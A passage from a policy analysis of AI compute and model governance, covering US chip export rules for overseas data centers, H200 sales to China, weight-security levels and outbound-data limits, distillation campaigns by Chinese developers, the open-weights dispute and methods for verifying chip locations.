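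"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach that limit. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, each chip in a GB200 system has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, are enough to reach it.

This is a tiny cluster by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than 50 years to do the computation that went into Grok 4. They are more useful for inference, since their memory can hold 58 copies of a one-terabyte model. The limit prevents a Chinese developer from renting a training cluster without a license, but still lets the developer run a small service or modest experiments.

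The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created category 4E091 but was never enforced, was looser in this respect. It would have let a recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That limit applied to shipments to a recipient, while the new one applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use. WilmerHale nevertheless expects more companies to reach the new limit.

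An operator has to add up the computing power it provides across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster defines as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. This definition seems to allow a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators whose data centers aren't connected, without any single operator exceeding the limit. These chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, which requires them to exchange corrections constantly, but they could handle inference or many separate experiments.

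The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese client, whether the supplier needs a license depends on the client's nationality. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a supplier who can't get the necessary information about a data center's customers must assume that the data center will break the rule. Many suppliers will struggle to get this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that data centers may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

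A data center is exempt if it provides computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, which rank products or posts for users, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The bureau does not consider these systems a comparable security threat. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, but an inspector would have to see what the chips were running to confirm that no such system was in use.

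#### Duties after export

Under older export rules, most of the compliance work came before shipment. Under the new rule, an operator can need a license years after the chips arrive. Suppose a Finnish data center buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the operator needs a U.S. license before the rental begins, even if it bought the chips secondhand and did not import them.

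Suppliers have to tell each recipient about this duty. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply, so the rule still covers the chips when they are built into a foreign server.

Data centers that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face "future export restrictions". Operators have some reason to comply, because without access to American chips they cannot replace broken ones or buy the next generation. Legal 500 points out that the bureau has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the 90 days end.

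#### Newly covered countries

The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a license regardless of the buyer, bringing the total to about 45. The bureau believes chips sent to these five are more likely than usual to end up with someone else. American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt there if the supplier reports each month who received the chips, how many, and which model. The United Arab Emirates gets easier treatment. Most shipments there need a license, but officials presume approval, and some pre-approved recipients need none.

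The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives foreign governments a reason to cooperate. Without their cooperation, American officials would struggle to check what a foreign data center does with its chips or who its customers are.

### Sales of the H200 to China

While the United States was preparing to restrict rentals, it also allowed some direct sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also the same, more than six times that of the H20.

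The Federal Register rule that put this policy into effect in January 2026 caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and bars exports that would reduce the supply to American buyers. It also requires Chinese recipients to screen their users so that unauthorized parties cannot reach the chips remotely. President Trump said the United States would receive 25% of the sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

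The cap of one half could allow very large exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. Tencent's share of the approvals was 150,000 chips and Alibaba's was 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

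If each of those approved American chips is equivalent to one H100, together they equal about 5% of the world's AI compute by Stanford HAI's count, and China's share is only about 10%. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950 chips in 2026, and its published figures put each at roughly half an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. The American chips would therefore have provided more than twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

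None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The policy therefore provides little evidence about how much large legal sales would help Chinese AI. It does show that under case-by-case review, how much sales are restricted depends heavily on who is deciding.

### Congress and the allies

Congress is considering whether to take some of these decisions away from the president. Early in 2026, a House committee approved a version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2. Under that version, exporters would need a license for chips above one performance level and could not sell chips above a higher level to China at all. Congress could also block a license by joint resolution, but the resolution would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

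David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would limit the president's ability to position the United States against China. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee, worried that it would turn Congress into a regulator and delay chip production. Supporters compared the bill to Congress's review of foreign arms sales.

The committee's senior Democrat said its version would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years. Reports disagree about the later text. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so at first the act would mostly turn his existing policy into law. The White House added provisions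 on overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If Congress passes them, the November rule will probably have a firmer legal basis.

The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies to stop sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, then extend US controls to those allies' companies. This would hurt companies such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier draft would also have barred these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current draft would require them to get American permission instead, which is a significant concession because the machines need regular maintenance to keep working.

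On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add both acts to the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips. None of the three was law at that point. Both chambers have to pass the final bill and the president has to sign it, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* explains. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, so the acts have a good chance, but individual provisions can still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied against a measure that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

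The administration has also sought voluntary cooperation. In November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry relies on, according to VOA (2026).

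China's Foreign Ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups of countries. The list of signatories may matter more for controlling chips than the wording does. Neither Taiwan, home to TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home to ASML, signed. Singapore signed, and the next week American exporters began to need licenses to ship advanced chips there.

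### Whether denial works

Chinese companies have obtained many chips that the rules were meant to keep from them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, claimed Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. The administration was then considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies, so his claim is not neutral evidence. If he is right, the controls failed to stop China from training one of the world's best open-weight models. But Moonshot would also have gone to some trouble to get American chips, which suggests that Chinese ones were not an adequate substitute.

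Enforcement has been slow even in prominent cases. According to a *New York Times* account that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, after the case had become a political scandal. An Entity List entry cuts off a company's legal supply, but it is not a criminal conviction and does not recover chips that have already gone to China.

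The best evidence that the controls nevertheless have an effect comes from Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, he said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8%. By Huawei's published speeds, 200,000 of these chips equal about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could do the computation that went into Grok 4 in about five months, so the request was realistic for a frontier developer. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

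Liang had some incentive to blame hardware, since it gave his investors an explanation for DeepSeek's position. But he was speaking privately, and his figures fit Huawei's total output. DeepSeek alone wanted more than a quarter of the chips Huawei expected to make that year, and other Chinese AI companies were competing for the rest.

The controls probably reduce China's total compute by a large amount, even though some computing power gets past them. They have done much less to hold back Chinese models, which trail American ones by only months. A developer with too few chips can train on a rival's outputs, look for more efficient methods or concentrate its hardware on one important run. Saving computing power is harder when serving millions of users or running large numbers of AI agents, so a shortage of chips may limit how widely China can use AI more than it limits the quality of its best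 model.

Critics argue that the controls are self-defeating because they push China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue, experienced customers and a reason to expand. Liang's order for 200,000 chips is an example of that demand. If China eventually makes enough competitive chips, the United States will lose both a large market and its ability to cut off supply.

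Transformer's reply accepts that the controls speed up China's industry but argues that timing matters more. Even Liang, who is fairly optimistic about Chinese chips in the long run, expects them to take years to catch up. OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant in 2026 on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. If such systems begin to improve AI faster than people can, a few years' lead in compute could become permanent.

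The reply assumes that AI progress will be fast. If progress is slower, China would have time to overcome the shortage, and the critics would have the better case. But the critics also need to explain how selling more American chips now would slow Huawei down, since it already has more orders than it can fill. For the next few years, extra imports would mostly add to China's supply of compute rather than replace Chinese chips. Sales could still discourage investment in new Chinese factories, but only if investors believed that Washington would keep allowing the sales, and American policy on the H200 has changed too often to give them much reason to believe that.

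## Restricting model weights

Restricting model weights means keeping them secret. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it as often as they like, and the owner cannot get the copies back or confirm that they have been deleted. Chip restrictions control where goods go, so if a shipment reaches the wrong buyer, a government can still block the next one and wait for the diverted chips to age.

Other people can also gain access to a model's abilities without the weights file being transferred. Abilities can spread beyond a model's owner in four ways, and each needs a different control.

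| How the ability leaves | What others obtain | What can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The weights file | The owner's security. The law can punish a thief but cannot undo the theft. |
| Publication | The weights file, for anyone who wants it | A law against publishing. US export rules do not apply to published weights. |
| Access through a service | Answers, for as long as the service stays on | The owner's terms of use, or a license requirement |
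| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Checks on accounts and queries, or sanctions on the company that copies |

These controls cannot replace one another. Guards and encryption do not stop a paying customer from using a model's answers to train another model, and requiring licenses for foreign customers has no effect on weights that are already on the internet.

### Theft and the five security levels

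The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from RAND, an American research institute (RAND, 2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover. They then estimated which attackers could use each method and set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

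| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying difficult |
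| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that keep the weights encrypted except while computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

A developer has to meet every requirement of a security level to reach it, because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Good encryption is little help if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

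In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Such operations are rare and secret, so neither side had much evidence.

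Public estimates put the leading developers well below the top of the scale. In an undated talk, *Security*, the head of the nonprofit SL5 Task Force guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Consistent with that, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, aimed to protect its weights from most attackers, but not from state programs that specifically target the company. AI Lab Watch also complains that Google DeepMind describes its planned security measures as mere recommendations. If these estimates are right, a major intelligence service that made a frontier model its top priority would have a good chance of stealing its weights.

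Lapses have also occurred at a much lower level than state espionage. Attack Surface AI describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Reaching a model as a user is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident suggests that a developer's partners can be easier to breach than the developer itself.

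The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching the top level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes keeping the weights in "enclaves", small groups of machines within a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only approved and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave, and staff could enter the secure area only under a two-person rule.

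Developers cannot yet buy everything this requires. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to keep intruders out of their memory, and that the security guarantees for commercial chips do not cover physical attacks. Chip makers need years to change such features. The draft also does not settle whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

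Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the methods used to make them. A later RAND report points out that a developer can gather its weights in one place, whereas its research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival that learns a better training method still needs chips and months of work to use it, so leaked methods do damage more slowly than stolen weights, but leaks are much harder to prevent.

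### Limits on outbound data

Both SL4 and the SL5 draft limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit exploits the difference in size between an answer, which takes up a few kilobytes, and the weights of a large model, which take up a terabyte or more. Transferring a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second (8×10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 million seconds).

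If the hardware enforces the limit, even a thief who has taken over every computer inside has to wait, which gives the defenders three months to notice. The thief could cut the wait to 46 days by storing each weight in half as many bits, but this would make the stolen model somewhat worse.

A link of one megabit per second is enough for a fair amount of legitimate use. It can carry about 31,000 word fragments per second, at about 32 bits each. If the model writes 50 fragments per second for each user, about 600 people or AI agents can use it at once, which would suit a research team.

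A commercial service handling a million simultaneous conversations at that speed, however, sends out 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who disguised the weights as answers could get a terabyte out in 83 minutes. The operator could limit each server to one megabit per second, so that a thief who controlled a single server would need 93 days. But every group of servers that runs the model needs its own copy of the weights, so a thief who controlled 1,600 servers could take a different piece from each and still finish in 83 minutes.

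RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defense that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since the limits suit a model used by a few hundred researchers far better than one open to the public.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their standard to training and internal use. They expect that once AI can automate AI research, a frontier model's economic value will come increasingly from work inside the company rather than from customers. They may be right, but developers currently need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, and a company that moved its best model into an enclave would give up that model's sales.

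The limit also interferes with training across several sites, because a full set of corrections to a model's weights is about as large as the model itself. The draft requires any transfer above the limit to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites exchanging corrections this way once a day, but concede that such training may be infeasible. A developer that wanted SL5 security would therefore have a strong reason to keep each training run at one site.

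### How many thefts are known

Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the file to selected outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a closed developer's own servers would withstand an attack.

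At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and for details of their defenses. Khanna argued that a single theft could erase the American lead over China, and that a country's security had never depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

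The short record of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. State hackers often remain in a network for years before anyone finds them, and the victim may never notice the theft. But a state that can download a model only months behind the frontier, or train its own on the answers of a rival's model, has less need to risk a break-in.

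### The letter of June 12, 2026

Until 2026, the US government let American companies decide almost entirely for themselves whether people abroad could use their models over the internet. Even category 4E091, the unenforced export category for model weights, did not restrict such access. That changed on June 12, when Anthropic received a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released days earlier.

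The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, describes it as an "is-informed letter", a notice that tells one company that certain exports now need a license. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen employees.

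Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

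The letter did not explain the specific danger. Press reports cited by Mayer Brown trace it to an American company that told senior officials researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that this was serious. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government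 has not published evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

#### Objections from lawyers and allies

Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq lists several reasons to doubt that the letter was lawful:

- The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name the item.
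- In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.
- The pending Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if the department already had power over remote access.
- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

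Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside.

The political objection came from allies. National Law Review reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned, in front of President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, about an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said this would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that build on their models. No notice of the letter appeared in the Federal Register, so a foreign business could not have known about the rule in advance or commented on it.

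#### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5, but National Law Review reports that Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown. In July Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to release its next models first to a small group whose members it had disclosed to officials.

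The legal objections are strong, but they did not affect the outcome. Anthropic complied within hours, and the models were back, at least in part, before any court could rule. A government evidently has a great deal of practical power over a closed model, because one company can turn it off everywhere at once. The drawback is that foreign customers now know this, and a bank or ministry that wants a model nobody else can switch off can download a Chinese one.

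### Distillation

A developer can distill a rival's model through accounts with the rival's service, without breaking into its systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Anthropic made a larger accusation on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. Euronext reports that Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, saying operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the questions focused on software engineering and on reasoning for AI agents, Claude's most commercially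 valuable skills. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Such a campaign is hard to spot because the traffic is spread across many accounts. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Limits on outbound data do not help either. If each answer had 1,000 word fragments, the whole campaign would have collected about 115 gigabytes of text, at an average of about a quarter of a megabit per second. That is below the limit of one megabit per second that delays a thief copying model weights for three months.

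On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning. According to MeriTalk, they said six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of word fragments from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

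China rejects the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. The article also notes that American developers trained their own models on pirated books and scraped web pages, and cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to produce early training data.

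The agencies' evidence of large-scale distillation seems solid, since several American developers report the same pattern. Their claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is harder to accept given the public figures. Under the assumption above, the Alibaba campaign collected 29 billion word fragments, less than 0.2% of the 17 trillion needed to train a trillion-weight model with 10^26 operations, so a developer still has to do most of its own training. But a relatively small amount of good material can matter a lot in post-training, and the campaign reportedly targeted skills that developers teach at that stage.

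#### What can be done about it

Developers have some defenses. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic looks for prompts that try to make Claude reveal its reasoning word for word, bans the accounts and blocks the organizations behind them. Anthropic also has its models show a summary of their reasoning, which is less useful for training than the original. These measures work poorly against a company that buys chat logs from third-party services, because the logs come from genuine customers. Unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations" also let Chinese users get around regional blocks.

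The law offers less protection against distillation. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends questions to the model. If he is right, export rules do not cover distillation at all. The letter of June 12 was based on the opposite view, and if a court upheld that view, the government could require a license for each foreign customer. That would hinder distillation, but it would also shut out ordinary customers.

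The White House promised in April 2026 to share information with developers and work out good practices with them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten any Chinese laboratory. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, goes further. It would have the government identify the companies responsible and consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing financial sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sanctions could make distillation more expensive for a company like Alibaba, which has a large international business, but they would have less effect on a company that is already cut off. Z.ai (Zhipu) was already on the Entity List when it released the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity.

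### The dispute over publishing weights

Publication is the hardest of the four routes to control, because the owner wants the weights to spread. Distillation makes publication more consequential. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), a testimony to Congress, explains that a model trained on another's answers acquires some of its abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse those abilities once the developer publishes the copy. This technical point is right, although Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other large companies support, and its members lose sales to such copies.

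The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes the fullest recent case for concern, in a joint investigation with the House committee on China published in November. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off an account, but users control the models they download, and the committees estimate that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Users can also modify a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it very difficult to trace.

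The committees' main example is Zhipu's newest model. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated in October that the same model was six to seven months behind, so the two findings differ less than the committees' wording implies. The committees also cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

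Opponents of limits include some of the largest American technology companies. In July 2026 Nvidia published an open letter, backed by Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warning against "premature restrictions" on open weights. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, the companies argue that open models can strengthen safety and cybersecurity and speed up innovation. Outside researchers can examine a model more thoroughly if they have its weights, and a hospital or bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. Nvidia also has a commercial motive, because everyone who runs an open model needs chips.

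American limits on publication, like a secrecy law, would not bind Chinese developers, whose models are already widely used. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, and that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many users would switch to Chinese models, and the dangerous abilities would still be available. The committees seem to accept part of this argument. They found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, and their first set of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

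Limiting which model weights American developers can publish makes most sense for the few models that are well ahead of those people can already download, because publishing one of them gives every attacker new capabilities. Even then, the limit would delay attackers' access by only several months.

A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, about five months before a comparable open model appeared. The delay gave real protection to a bank that repaired its systems in that time, but almost none to one that lacked access or did not make the repairs.

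The delay would last longer if China restricted publication too. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did limit access, American restrictions would no longer simply cede the market to Chinese developers, and the two governments might share an interest in keeping the most dangerous weights unpublished.

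## Verifying how many AI chips exist and where they are

An export license records where a chip is supposed to go, but finding out where it is now requires verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the owner is following a rule. Chips are easier to verify than model weights because they can't be copied and only a few factories make them. Inspectors would have to establish how many chips exist, confirm that declared chips are where their owners say they are, and look for undeclared ones.

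### Chip accounting

If every owner has been honest, this equation holds:

chips made − chips destroyed = chips declared

If the left side is larger, some chips are missing, and their owners have hidden them, lost them or scrapped them without reporting it. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium, but they have to weigh and sample it, and some of it gets left behind in pipes and filters. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so in principle inspectors can count them exactly.

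Inspectors can learn how many AI chips have been made from factory records, and TSMC's records would cover most of the world's production. Counting finished chips would be more accurate than counting the silicon wafers they are cut from, because some chips on every wafer are faulty. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If inspectors knew that 100,000 wafers had been made but not whether 80% or 85% of the chips worked, their count could be off by 300,000 chips.

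Memory makers' records provide a check on chip factories' records. Each H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make most of this memory. A factory that left 100,000 H100s out of its records would also have to explain where 500,000 memory stacks had gone.

Factory records are less reliable for identifying who owns the chips. Huawei allegedly used front companies to have TSMC make chips for it. TSMC's records would still have included those chips, but under the wrong customer's name. Huawei's current Ascend chips come from Chinese factories, and foreign inspectors could see those factories' records only if China agreed.

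The biggest gap is in chips made before the accounting began. Companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and no international body was tracking them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be over 2% of all AI chips shipped by then. The true number could be quite different, because researchers must infer it from the schemes investigators have discovered.

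Even a small undercount of chips produced matters. Suppose the records show that factories made 10 million chips, and owners have declared or destroyed all 10 million. If the production figure is 1% too low, someone could be hiding 100,000 chips. That many H100s would have about as much computing power as DeepSeek wanted for training a frontier model. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about seven hours to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

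A hidden stock of chips from before the accounting began is unlikely to keep up with the frontier, because the chips wear out and their owner cannot openly buy replacements. But with better algorithms, the owner could still use them to produce a model that an agreement had banned as dangerous.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors can check the declared chips by visiting the data centers that hold them. MIRI's *Summary* compares these visits to inspections under the START nuclear weapons treaty, and says inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras. Inspectors would need permission to enter the buildings, but Scher and Thiergart say governments could start immediately because none of this needs new technology.

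An inspection would begin with the operator declaring the serial number and position of every chip. Inspectors could count the chips fairly quickly, since 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks of Nvidia's 72-chip system. A count alone would not reveal chips the operator had borrowed from another site for the day, but serial numbers would if inspectors compared the lists from different sites or visited several sites at once.

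A chip can report its serial number electronically, but the operator controls the software that passes the number on. Inspectors would therefore open some randomly chosen servers and compare the physical chips with the list. If 1% of the 100,000 entries were false, checking 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 0.1% (100 entries) were false, they would have to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

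They would also look for signs of tampering, such as an opened case or a replaced part, and could run a test calculation on some chips. A weaker chip falsely labeled as an H100 would take too long to finish.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal is a numbered tag placed across a server case or rack door, which can't be opened without breaking the tag. Cameras are pointed at the racks and exits. Scher and Thiergart see the main purpose of these measures as making sure that declared chips do not leave the building.

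Repairs complicate this, because operators have to replace chips that fail. If 5% failed each year, a site with 100,000 chips would remove about 14 a day, and staff would have to break a seal each time. Inspectors would also need to keep the failed chips under seal until they could watch them being destroyed. Otherwise, an operator could report working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

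Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that operators who know when inspectors are coming can remove incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones.

Chips are harder to track between the factory and the data center. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to have employees follow a production run to its destination and account for every sealed crate, which is too expensive for millions of chips. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the server.

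### Location by signal delay

Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

The signal travels both ways, so the calculation is:

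maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

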